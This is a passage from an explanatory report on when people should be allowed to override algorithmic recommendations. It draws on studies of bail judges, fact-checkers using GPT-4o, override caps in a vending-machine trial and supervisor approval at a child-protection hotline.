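Measured misconduct was 1.5 points below the algorithm's rate among the high-skill judges (standard error 0.7) and 3.5 points above it among the low-skill judges (standard error 0.5). Those averages exaggerate the gap because the researchers calculated them from the same cases they had used to sort the judges, so lucky judges were more likely to end up in the high-skill group and unlucky ones in the low-skill group. Applying the worked example's formula to the −1.5 gives about zero.

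Dividing the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups is defensible for research on what better judges do differently, since the high-skill group surely contains most of the good ones. For policy, the low-skill label is much safer to use than the high-skill label. Based on the study's probabilities, no more than about four of the 43 low-skill judges should be better than the algorithm. But a court that gave special override rights to all 19 high-skill judges would mostly be trusting people who do worse than the algorithm.

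### Whether skill lasts

A rating is useful only if it predicts how the person will decide future cases. Angelova and colleagues tested this by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, they compared a shrunken score from the earlier cases with the raw score from the later ones.

A judge whose earlier score was 1 point worse than a colleague's later did 0.69 points worse on average (standard error 0.27). This is good evidence that the ratings capture something lasting, since the figure would be near zero if the earlier differences were pure luck. But the range within two standard errors is 0.15 to 1.23, so the ratings might be almost perfectly calibrated or might greatly overstate the differences between judges.

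They also report a correlation of 0.64 between the earlier scores and later performance, after adjusting for statistical noise. This figure describes how well the early scores predict a judge's true later skill. Without the adjustment, the early scores explain only 8% of the variation in the later ones, a correlation of about 0.28. The scores are therefore moderately good evidence about skill, but weak evidence about one year's results. A manager who compares two years of scores will see something like the lower figure, with many names moving up and down the list, and may wrongly conclude that the scores are worthless.

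Skill may also change as people get used to the software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) argues for measuring the immediate effect of algorithmic help separately from habituation and changes in skill that build up with repeated use. A rating from someone's first months with an algorithm may be out of date, so older cases should count for less.

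### Shortcuts that fail

Weak judges would be much easier to identify by a visible characteristic, and the bail study tested eight. The middle column shows how each characteristic changes a judge's chance of having the high-skill label. The last column shows how it changes her measured score, where a positive number means more misconduct. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Characteristic | Chance of high-skill label (points) | Measured score (points) |
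|---|---|---|
| Override rate, per extra point | −1.4 (1.7) | +0.20 (0.12) |
| Above-median experience | +0.7 (11.9) | +1.1 (0.8) |
| Male | −9.9 (15.2) | −1.1 (1.0) |
| White | +11.6 (19.2) | −0.3 (1.2) |
| Registered Republican | +21.1 (14.6) | +1.6 (0.9) |
| Law degree | +18.0 (12.4) | −1.0 (0.9) |
| Former prosecutor | +3.0 (20.5) | −0.7 (0.9) |
| Former police officer | −24.6 (11.8) | +2.5 (0.7) |

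Only a police career has a statistically significant link with skill. For experience, sex and party, the estimates in the two columns have opposite signs. The standard errors are large, so the study doesn't prove that these characteristics are irrelevant, but nobody could use them to choose whom to restrict.

The police result is fairly weak. Once the researchers control for the other characteristics, the link with the high-skill label is no longer statistically significant, although the link with the measured score remains significant. On its own, a police career explains 4% of the variation in the labels and 15% of the variation in the scores. Many former officers must therefore do better than many of their colleagues, and a rule based on career history would restrict the wrong people.

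Every case-management system can count overrides, and a high override rate is a sensible reason to look at somebody's record first. It can't replace the record, because a court that restricted all frequent overriders would also restrict those who override often and well. The estimated misconduct rate is about 2 points higher for a 10-point higher override rate, but chance could easily account for the difference. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode more often ended up with worse hires.

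### Building a record good enough to use

The bail study's minimum of 100 cases is reasonable for estimating the share of judges who do badly, but too low for decisions about individuals. In the worked example, 100 cases give a judge's own record only a fifth of the weight, so most of her rating comes from her colleagues' records. Her own record gets half the weight at about 400 cases, and an organisation might reasonably use that as its minimum for restricting anyone. A fixed minimum gives people a reason to stay just under it, for example by passing cases to colleagues. One defence is to add up cases over several years, because people could then stay under the minimum only by avoiding the job itself.

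An organisation that rates individuals also has to adjust for differences in case mix between shifts and periods, at least as carefully as the bail study did. Even then, people who can swap shifts or return difficult files can improve their scores by avoiding cases where they expect to do badly, and the records will not show what they saw before returning a file. Random assignment prevents most of this if the cases a person hands on still count in her record.

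A faster way to build a record is to have everyone decide the same closed cases, for which the outcomes are known. Nobody then has an easier caseload, and a new judge could work through a few hundred files in weeks. In bail, outcomes are known only for defendants who were released, so the test leaves out the kind of person whom almost every judge jails. People may also take more care than usual if they know they are being tested, so where the work is done on paper or on screen, it helps to mix the test files into the ordinary queue. They may also pass on the answers, so it helps to replace the files regularly.

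The test should show staff the algorithm's recommendation, because skill at working alone is a poor guide to skill at working with software. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes research by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated people's ability alone and with an AI system and found that the two were statistically distinct. They studied collaboration with AI in general, not overriding a risk score, but their finding is a good reason not to rank staff by an exam taken without the algorithm.

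A good score can also come from a habit that needs no human judgement. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who used an algorithm, sets three conditions for calling an action expert: the action helps the student, the adviser chose it using relevant information the algorithm lacked, and it worked because of that targeting. An adviser who recommends a schedule to every student fails the second condition, however useful schedules are. Similarly, a judge might beat the algorithm simply by giving more weight to parole status in every case. The court would do better to add her rule to the algorithm, where it would improve the recommendations every judge receives, than to give her wider override rights.

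The easiest way to game any of these measures is to stop overriding the algorithm. A judge who follows its ranking in every case has a true score of zero, which is better than about 90% of the judges in the bail study. If she always does this, her defendants are no worse off than under automation, but the court loses the benefit of her knowledge. She could also comply only when a review is due, in which case her rating would not reflect how she usually decides. Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern among judges who became more compliant just before an election, then returned to normal soon after it. Continuous scoring, with no announced review period, gives judges less opportunity to do this.

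## Dividing cases between the algorithm and people

Restricting a judge's override rights treats all her cases alike, but a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still do better on the cases where the algorithm is close to guessing. An organisation can keep that benefit by choosing which cases go to a person. Agarwal and colleagues set out a method for this in the August 2026 version of their paper on selective automation, and tested it on 3,501 people checking facts.

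### The automation rule

The method applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. It starts from the probability, $x$, that an AI system assigns to the answer "true". This probability has to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of the statements given an $x$ of 0.8 are true. An organisation with records of past outcomes can recalibrate a system that fails this test.

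If the organisation automates a case, it takes the likelier answer and is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$, which is 80% whether $x$ is 0.8 or 0.2. If it shows $x$ to a person and lets her decide, she is right with probability $V(x)$. It should automate wherever

$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x).$$

A person who used the AI's probability perfectly would never do worse than automation, because she could copy the AI whenever she had nothing to add. Automation therefore improves accuracy only where people misuse the prediction.

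$V$ combines a person's private information, effort and biases, but the organisation can estimate it without separating them, by showing people $x$ for a while and recording how often they are right at each value. That requires knowing the right answer in every case, so selective labels would distort $V$ in a bail court just as they distort $\Delta_j$.

The rule also counts both kinds of error equally, which would be wrong for bail. Where about 15% of defendants would commit misconduct if released, few have an $x$ above 0.5, so a court that maximised accuracy would release nearly everybody. The method allows other aims. If the court considers a harmful release $k$ times as bad as a needless detention, automation has an expected loss of $\min(kx, 1-x)$ per case, and the court should automate where this is below the average loss from the judges' decisions at the same $x$. Somebody still has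 to choose $k$, which is a threshold preference. A judge with a different preference will score worse on $V$ even if she ranks defendants well, because $V$, unlike override skill, does not hold the release rate fixed.

### Predicting policies nobody has tried

People may behave differently once the policy changes. If an organisation automates the easy cases, for instance, its staff will know that only doubtful ones reach them. Agarwal and colleagues assume that $V$ stays the same whatever the organisation discloses, meaning that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability implied by the AI's message. A message of "70%" must have the same effect as "either 50% or 90%, equally likely", and the wording must not matter. Under this assumption, an organisation can estimate $V$ once and then calculate the accuracy of policies it has never tried, including ones that hide the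 prediction.

The assumption allows people to put too much weight on their own opinion, or to make less effort when the AI is confident, as long as their response depends only on $x$. The assumption is likely to fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose they have exactly the same information. If the AI is at 50%, so is the person, and she is right half the time. But if the AI is certain of the answer and the organisation tells her only "50%", hiding which answer it is, her own evidence still gives her the answer every time. Her accuracy therefore differs between the two situations even though the message is the same.

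The fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (about 0.2 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The overlap between human and algorithm is probably larger in bail, where judges can see much of the criminal history behind the score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who ignore such overlap and treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence. In the model, the amount of overlap helps determine whether AI assistance improves or impairs decisions.

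How often people see advice may matter too. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online participants to predict whether defendants would violate their release terms. Everyone first made their own prediction. An algorithm's assessment scored 0.769 on the researchers' measure of influence among people who saw it at random times and 0.321 among those who saw it every time. If people elsewhere respond similarly, a policy that shows advice less often will change $V$.

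### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 Americans online and gave each 30 statements based on Wikipedia, which produced 45,030 judgements. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of a further $20. For every statement, they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which had no internet access in the experiment.

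People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% from following the AI in every case. But they did much better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. At an $x$ of 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, against 50% for automation, and at 0.81, about 79% of the time, against 81%. The best policy was to automate statements with an $x$ below 0.33 or above 0.69 and leave the rest to people who could see the AI's prediction.

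The researchers tested this policy and four others in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, who made 80,000 judgements. Each person judged eight statements under every policy, so differences in skill between participants could not distort the comparison. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) had announced this design beforehand in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, an amendment to their public research plan.

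| Policy | Accuracy predicted from July | Accuracy in September |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without the prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see only a low, middle or high prediction | 73.2% | 72.5% |
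| People decide everything without the prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points and the third policy, which amounts to free override, by 2.6 points. Free override was therefore about a point worse than full automation.

Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the prediction for the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). A prediction close to 50% carries little information. Participants who didn't see it still knew that 57% of the statements they received were true, and this seems to have been nearly as useful. When people had to decide every case, seeing the prediction added 3.5 points. A coarse version with three levels worked just as well as the exact probability, which is reassuring for courts whose tools report risk in a few broad categories.

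The forecasts for the two automation policies were easier to get right than the others. Participants never saw the automated statements, and the researchers credited those with the accuracy that $x$ implied. More than half of the statements were automated, so any error in predicting human performance had less effect on these forecasts. The forecast was least accurate for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than expected. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people, which slightly violates the assumption. The researchers had therefore expected AI assistance to add 6.2 points rather than the 3.5 it did add, but the error did not change which policies were best.

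Selective automation also cut average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero.

### Why people did worse than the AI they could see

People who lose accuracy by departing from a confident prediction must be giving it too little weight relative to their own view. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants did this mostly because they overrated themselves, not because they underrated the AI. When participants said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimated that perfect use of the information would raise accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting the overconfidence alone would raise it by 1.7 points, and correcting the neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

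Professionals may weigh the AI's information differently. In an earlier study of radiologists, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors found that doctors underweighted the AI's information relative to their own. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence, the radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The researchers hypothesize that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs do the reverse. The radiology study reached a similar conclusion about policy, that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a person alone, and few to a person assisted by the AI.

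Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggerating the AI's confidence to compensate would help only until people learned to discount the exaggeration. Accuracy might initially reach 74.7%, nearly as high as with selective automation, but would then fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest disclosure.

Participants also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, spending about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. This did little harm on average, since the accuracy of their independent judgement fell by only about 0.1 points. The paper cites a study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions cut effort by nearly 40% and made overall decisions worse. An organisation with staff like those recruiters might do better to show them less precise predictions.

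### What changes with a stronger AI

If $V$ describes people rather than software, an organisation can reuse it when it upgrades the software. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model at the frontier in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements:

| AI system | Full automation | People decide everything and see the prediction | Automate confident cases, people decide the rest | Share of cases left to people |
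|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide about one case in seven, but this would improve on full automation by less than half a point, because in most of those cases they are barely better than the AI. Free override goes from slightly better than full automation to 3.4 points worse. An organisation that upgrades its algorithm without changing its override policy may therefore lose part of the improvement.

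These are calculations, since nobody in the experiment worked with Sol. People might defer more to a system they knew to be better. The reference answers are also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Results from fact-checking may also overstate how quickly people become unnecessary. Participants reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, so some of their advantage over GPT-4o probably came from searching the web, which Sol can also do. A caseworker who has visited a family knows things that no search will find. Better software removes her advantage only if the organisation records what she saw and gives it to the algorithm.

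### When decision-makers differ

The experiment used one $V$ for everybody. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation could estimate $V$ separately for different kinds of people, and a natural extension of their method is to do so for each individual. Suppose that $x$ is 0.75, so automation is right 75% of the time. A person with a $V$ of 0.82 at this point should decide, while the organisation should automate the same case for a person with a $V$ of 0.68. The following invented figures carry the example through to other values of $x$:

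| $x$ | Automation | Person A | Person B | A's cases | B's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 78% | 62% | A decides | B decides |
| 0.75 | 75% | 82% | 68% | A decides | Automate |
| 0.95 | 95% | 93% | 85% | Automate | Automate |

B does worse than the algorithm over most of the range but better where the algorithm's predictions are close to chance. A's good record does not justify letting her decide the cases where the algorithm's predictions are almost certain.

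Estimating a whole curve for one person takes far more data than estimating one score. If one person's 600 cases are spread evenly over ten bands of $x$, each band has 60, and their accuracy within a band has a standard error of about 5 points. A 7-point difference between their accuracy and the algorithm's could be luck. It makes sense to shrink each person's curve towards the group's, or to estimate one curve for each of a few skill groups.

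The fact-checking data do show differences between participants. The researchers used people's first 15 statements to divide them into better and worse performers, then estimated $V$ for each half from their other 15. Under the best common policy, predicted accuracy was 76.5% for the better half and 74.0% for the worse half. Giving each half its own cut-offs raised both figures by only 0.3 percentage points. Splitting people by effort, overconfidence or understanding of the instructions produced no larger gains.

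The gains are small because the person and the AI are equally accurate at a cut-off, so moving it slightly affects only cases where it hardly matters who decides. Tailoring the cut-off helps when people's curves are far apart, as A's and B's are. Dividing people into halves doesn't show how far apart the extremes were, and amateurs sharing the same search engine may differ less than judges do. Still, the result shows that knowing who is better does not guarantee much benefit from separate cut-offs.

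### Sending cases to the people who handle them best

Automating B's cases raises their accuracy from 68% to 75%, but giving them to A would raise it to 82%. Routing cases from weak decision-makers to strong ones is therefore an alternative to restricting the weak ones, and it can do better because restriction only hands their cases to the algorithm.

A's time is limited, however. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best policy under such limits gives each case to whichever person or system $a$ has the highest value of

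$$\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a,$$

where $\mu_a(x)$ is the expected accuracy on a case with features $x$ and $\lambda_a$ is a "shadow price", the accuracy that an extra slot in that person's schedule is worth elsewhere. If one person is better than everyone else at everything, she should get the cases where her lead is largest, which are not necessarily the ones she is most likely to get right.

Suppose A and B's office receives 200 cases at each of the three values of $x$, and A has time for 200 in total. She is most accurate at 0.95, but automation is even more accurate there. She is 7 points more accurate than automation at 0.75 and 16 points more accurate than B, the next best option, at 0.55, so all her time should go to the cases at 0.55. Any shadow price on her time between 7 and 16 points produces this allocation.

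| Policy | Correct out of 600 | A's cases | B's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Free override, cases shared equally | 468 | 300 | 300 |
| Selective automation, same cut-offs for both | 480 | 100 | 100 |
| Selective automation, separate cut-offs | 487 | 200 | 100 |
| Routing, A limited to 200 cases | 496 | 200 | 0 |

Routing gets 9 more cases right than separate cut-offs for the same amount of A's time. It also gives A only the hardest cases and B no cases at all.

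An organisation could send only override requests, rather than whole cases, to more skilled staff. B would keep her ordinary caseload, and a more skilled colleague would decide whenever she wanted to depart from the algorithm. B could still notice that something is wrong, but her colleague would need to know what she noticed. In bail cases, most of that information is in the report, but in child protection much of it may be in B's memory of a visit, and a written summary will leave some of it out.

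Routing overrides to the most skilled people could also overload them. Even if the bail court could identify the six or so judges who beat the algorithm, sending them everyone else's overrides would give each about 1,000 requests on top of their own cases. Routing is more realistic where skilled people are common or where automation has already removed most of the cases.

### Learning the allocation from records

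With many people and many kinds of case, nobody can draw up the allocation by hand. Computer scientists call learning it "learning to defer". *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses two models and an optimiser. One model predicts the right answer to each case. The other predicts how likely each person is to get it right, given the features of the case and who the person is. The optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimise total errors, weighted by their seriousness, without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Managers can change these limits every day to allow for holidays and shifts.

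This method needs only the right answer and one person's decision for each past case, whereas earlier methods needed everyone's decision on every case, which few organisations have. A single model covers the whole team, so what it learns about some people also helps with colleagues who have short records, much as in shrinkage. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a way to choose which opinions to collect for methods that need several per case. It matched the standard approach's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the expert queries.

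Alves and colleagues reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests on financial fraud alerts. But they simulated the nine fraud analysts, because no large public dataset had decisions from several real people. Simulated analysts have stable strengths that depend on recorded features, whereas real analysts get tired, learn, and may resent how cases are allocated.

Both methods assume that each case has a right answer whatever the decision-maker does. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) deals with decisions, such as loan offers and bail, where the organisation sees only the result of the action it took. The system needs a record of who decided each case, what they chose, how it turned out and the facts that determined who received the case. It gives extra weight to outcomes that followed unusual choices, so they can stand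 in for similar cases in which people chose otherwise.

This works only if the data include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. That condition is hard to meet for override policies, because the data lack the decision-makers' private information. The organisation can start recording that information in a usable form or, otherwise, compare judges who were assigned cases at random.

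Every action must also have had some chance of being chosen. If all judges jail a certain kind of defendant, no record shows what would happen if those defendants were released. Gao and colleagues suggest assuming in some settings that an option experts never choose is bad. That may be reasonable for moderators who always delete a certain kind of post, but it would be dangerous in a bail court where most judges do worse than the algorithm, because the algorithm would learn any mistake the judges share.

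A system can also learn while it operates. Wu and colleagues designed one that updates its estimate of each person after every outcome and lowers the priority of anyone who has had more than their planned share of cases. Everyone with a planned share above zero keeps receiving cases, so the system keeps learning about them. This approach suits tasks where the right answer is known quickly. A bail case can take months to resolve, so the estimates would lag by at least that long.

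Skilled people may not welcome this division of cases. In *Mechanism Reform*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024) simulated a new way of assigning child-protection cases to investigators. It cut by 11% the number of children placed in foster care who would have been safe at home, and also reduced the number left at home and later maltreated. The 11% figure comes from an early draft that the team has since replaced with *Reforming Rotations*. The researchers warned that an assignment system that ignored investigators' preferences between types of case would make them substantially worse off and might drive some to leave. An office could therefore lose its best people by giving them all the distressing cases. Smaller caseloads or higher pay for those who take the hard cases would be sensible.

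Routing also ends the random assignment that fair comparisons of skill depend on. One remedy is to keep a small share of cases, perhaps one in ten, outside the system and assign them at random among all staff. If that share includes some cases the organisation would normally automate, it can also see whether people have become better at them or the software has become worse.

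## Limiting overrides by caps, approval and suspension

Under selective automation, people still decide some cases, and some of them will override the algorithm badly. An organisation can cap the number of overrides, require a supervisor's approval or a written reason, allow overrides only in one direction or for certain cases, or suspend a person's right to override. These limits also block some good overrides, and they differ in how much benefit they lose relative to the harm they prevent.

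### Caps

Suppose two people in an office would each override the algorithm 100 times a year if there were no limits. The first is skilled. Twenty of her overrides improve the outcome by 5 units each, and the other 80 improve it by 0.5 units each. The second is unskilled, and each of his overrides makes the outcome worse by 1 unit. Without limits, she adds 140 units and he subtracts 100, for a net gain of 40.

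If the office caps both people at 20 overrides a year, she keeps her best ones, worth 100 units, and he does 20 units of harm, so the net gain doubles to 80. The cap helps because it reduces her gain by only 40 units while preventing 80 units of harm from him.

This depends on her knowing which of her overrides matter most. If she picked her 20 at random, they would be worth about 28, and the net gain would fall to 8, much worse than with no cap. With these numbers, she has to pick at least 12 of her 20 best overrides for the cap to help.

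Whether a cap works better than a ban also depends on how many people are skilled. In an office with one skilled person like her and nine unskilled people like him, the cap would produce a net loss of 80, so a complete ban would be better. The cap beats a ban only when more than one person in six is skilled. Only about 10% of judges in the bail study beat the algorithm, so a ban might have worked better there, depending on how valuable those judges' best overrides were.

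Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a cap on overrides in a randomised trial at a major Chinese vending-machine retailer. The company manages more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products, and an AI system decides how much to restock. The researchers assigned 553 workers to one of three policies: no overrides, free overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. A downward override means stocking less of a product than the system recommends.

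Unrestricted overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%, so workers were apparently holding back some products that customers wanted. Capped overrides cut inventory by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, without harming sales, although a trial can miss a very small loss.

Fewer overrides could explain part of this result, but the workers also chose better products to override when they had only two choices. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the effect of the overrides themselves as well as the effect of each policy as a whole.

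The gains were largest for experienced workers, who probably know more about which products sell. A cap therefore helps people who have useful knowledge but also make many marginal overrides, like the skilled person in the example, more than it helps the least skilled. But experience is an imperfect guide to skill, and the two had no clear link among the bail judges. The researchers also simulated a personalised policy, which raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but they have not reported a field trial of it.

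Staff may accept a small allowance for overrides more easily than a ban. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argue in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) that people will use algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

Caps can also encourage evasion. A worker who has used up her overrides may get the same result by changing the inputs, for example by reporting more stock than a machine holds. Others may treat the cap as a target and use spare overrides before they expire. An organisation can look for both by checking whether recorded inputs change after the cap begins and whether overrides bunch at the end of each period.

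### Saving overrides for later cases

A vending worker can compare the products in a machine before choosing two to override. A judge or caseworker usually sees cases one at a time, so she has to decide whether to use an override now or save it for a later case.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this choice for a person with $K$ overrides to use over $T$ periods. In each period, she sees how much an override would improve the outcome, a gain they call $\Delta$. It is zero when she has nothing to add to the standard recommendation. She should override only if there is a gain and it is at least

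$$\theta_{\tau,k} = V(\tau-1,k) - V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of periods left, including this one, $k$ is the number of overrides left, and $V$ is the best total outcome she can expect from later periods. The difference between the two values of $V$ is what the override is worth if she keeps it. The threshold falls when she has more overrides left, because each is less precious.

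The simplest case has two periods and one override ($T=2$, $K=1$). An override left over at the end is worthless, so in the second period she should use it for any gain at all. If $p$ is the chance that she has nothing to add, the expected value of saving the override is

$$\theta_{2,1} = (1-p)\,E[\Delta \mid \text{she has something to add}].$$

Suppose that she has something to add half the time and that the average gain is then 5. Saving the override is worth 2.5, so in the first period she should use it only for a gain of at least 2.5. How often that happens depends on how the gains vary:

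| | Steady gains | Rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when she has something to add | 4 or 6, equally likely | 1 (90% of the time) or 41 (10%) |
| Average gain when she has something to add | 5 | 5 |
| Threshold in the first period | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that she should override in the first period | 50% | 5% |
| Expected total gain if she follows the threshold | 3.75 | 4.43 |
| Expected total gain if she overrides at the first opportunity | 3.75 | 3.75 |

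When gains are steady, every opportunity is worth taking because waiting is unlikely to produce a much better one. If most opportunities are worth only 1 but a rare few are worth 41, using the override on a small gain gives up the chance to use it on a large one, and waiting for the larger gain raises her expected total by 18%.

Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern with more realistic distributions. In one set of two-period simulations, making very large gains more common relative to typical ones reduced the chance of overriding in the first period from about 32% to 20%. They also proved that multiplying every gain by the same amount does not change how often she should override, because the threshold rises in proportion, so a low override rate is not evidence that little is at stake.

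How long a cap should run depends on how often overrides help and how much is at stake. A shop where overrides bring small, regular gains can reset its cap every week with little loss. In intensive care, where a rare override might prevent a death, a weekly cap would encourage staff to use spare overrides on trivial cases and could leave them with none in an emergency. A longer period helps reduce trivial use, and a reserve of extra overrides that need approval helps cover emergencies.

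In the model, people know the gain from each override, and that gain is never negative. An unskilled person who follows the same rule with mistaken estimates will save his overrides for cases where they do harm.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm and no formal cap. The researchers used a simple decision tree to infer their usual practice from 34 facts about each household, then counted decisions that departed from it as overrides.

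Caseworkers were less likely to move a household down from transitional housing to a shelter when places in transitional housing had recently opened. An extra 4.4 exits from that housing in the previous week, a typical variation, was associated with 19% lower odds of such an override. The odds of overriding in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and higher in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most later months.

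These patterns are consistent with people rationing overrides, but the researchers call the results descriptive. Weekend staff shortages, for example, could leave more difficult cases for Monday, and caseworkers would then override more often even if they had not been saving overrides. The researchers also could not observe the gain from each override, so they could not tell whether the caseworkers used their discretion well.

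### Capping the size of overrides

A cap on the number of overrides treats a slight departure from the algorithm the same as a drastic one. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, analyses an alternative for hiring in which a manager can choose anyone as long as the average test score of her hires is high enough.

Suppose a manager has ten jobs to fill and the ten highest scorers average 80. If the firm requires an average of 75, her hires can score 50 points less in total. She could replace two of the ten with people who each score 25 points less, or all ten with people who each score 5 points less. A cap of two overrides would allow the first choice but not the second, and it would also let her hire the two lowest scorers.

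Frankel shows that this is the best rule when applicants' quality, the information about them and the manager's biases all follow bell curves. The required average should be higher for a manager with stronger biases or less private information. If the firm doesn't know how biased or well informed its manager is, a single minimum can still be the best rule under further conditions. But it will restrict both well-informed and strongly biased managers, because both want to depart far from the test results.

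A court could similarly limit the average risk score of the people a judge releases. It would also have to fix the number she releases, as the hiring model fixes the number of jobs. Otherwise, she could meet the limit by jailing more people.

### Approval and written reasons

A supervisor who can tell good overrides from bad ones may do better than a cap. In the two-person office, suppose she approves 90% of the skilled person's overrides and 40% of the unskilled person's, regardless of each override's value. The net gain is 126 minus 40, or 86, slightly more than the 80 from the cap. If she approves 90% of both, the net gain is 36, slightly less than under free override, so reviewing the 200 requests has brought no benefit.

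Requiring approval for overrides can still leave staff with much discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. A tool scores each report from 1 to 20 and labels some of the highest-scoring ones as mandatory to investigate. Workers need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate these. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that the county investigated 66% of the reports with this label, so staff overrode about one in three.

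A software fault allowed the researchers to check whether staff were overriding the mandatory labels that were wrong. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores for some reports. The county investigated only 57% of the reports mistakenly given a mandatory label, so staff did override incorrect labels more often than correct ones.

The hotline staff also corrected scores that were too low, which required no approval. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff seem to have spotted real problems.

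Among reports that met the criteria for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, but the scores, the label and the approval rule were all introduced together, so the study doesn't show how much approval itself contributed. The results may also depend on the staff, who had learned to judge reports before the tool existed and could still look up the underlying records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether people hired later would do as well.

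Organisations can also ask for a written reason. A manual for child-protection staff in South Australia, NCCD's *SDM initial risk assessment for abuse neglect policy procedures manual* (2021), requires both a reason and a supervisor's approval when a worker raises a family's risk rating at her own discretion. (NCCD is an American non-profit that develops such assessments.)

Requiring a written reason mainly prevents casual overrides that the worker doesn't think are worth a few minutes' work. It won't do much to stop someone who is confident and wrong, because he will have a reason ready. It can also block a good override by a worker who has noticed something worrying about a family but can't put it into words.

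*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes evidence that people unknowingly give more attention to the factors an algorithm highlights. A judge who gives "long criminal record" as her reason for an override may therefore be counting something already in the score. It would be better for the override form to ask what she knows that the algorithm does not use. Where outcomes are visible, the organisation can later check which reasons went with good overrides and add the useful facts to the algorithm.

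### One direction or certain cases only

The South Australian manual also lets workers use a discretionary override only to raise a family's rating, and only by one level. Allowing only increases makes sense if failing to help a child in danger is much worse than offering unnecessary help. Some versions of the same system let workers lower a rating, but only at a reassessment after at least six months, when they know the family better.

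A one-way rule changes how many people the agency intervenes with, as well as which ones. Suppose a tool rates 200 of 1,000 families as high-risk and workers raise another 50 to that level. The agency then has 250 high-risk families, however well the workers chose. If it can help only 200, it should raise the tool's cut-off so that the tool selects about 150, leaving room for the workers' choices. Otherwise, the overrides will lengthen the queue for everyone.

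Restricting overrides to certain kinds of cases can work without measuring individual skill. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants at a car parts retailer could override the recommendations of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, with losses on mature and declining products outweighing gains on products whose sales were growing. In the vending trial, capped overrides also produced larger gains on growth-stage products.

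The likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a growing product, so a merchant has more to add. The same reasoning supports allowing overrides only at scores where the algorithm is uncertain, which is close to selective automation. Both rules fail when something unusual happens outside the permitted range, such as a competitor withdrawing its version of a mature product. Merchants need a way to report such events.

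### Frequent overriders in hiring

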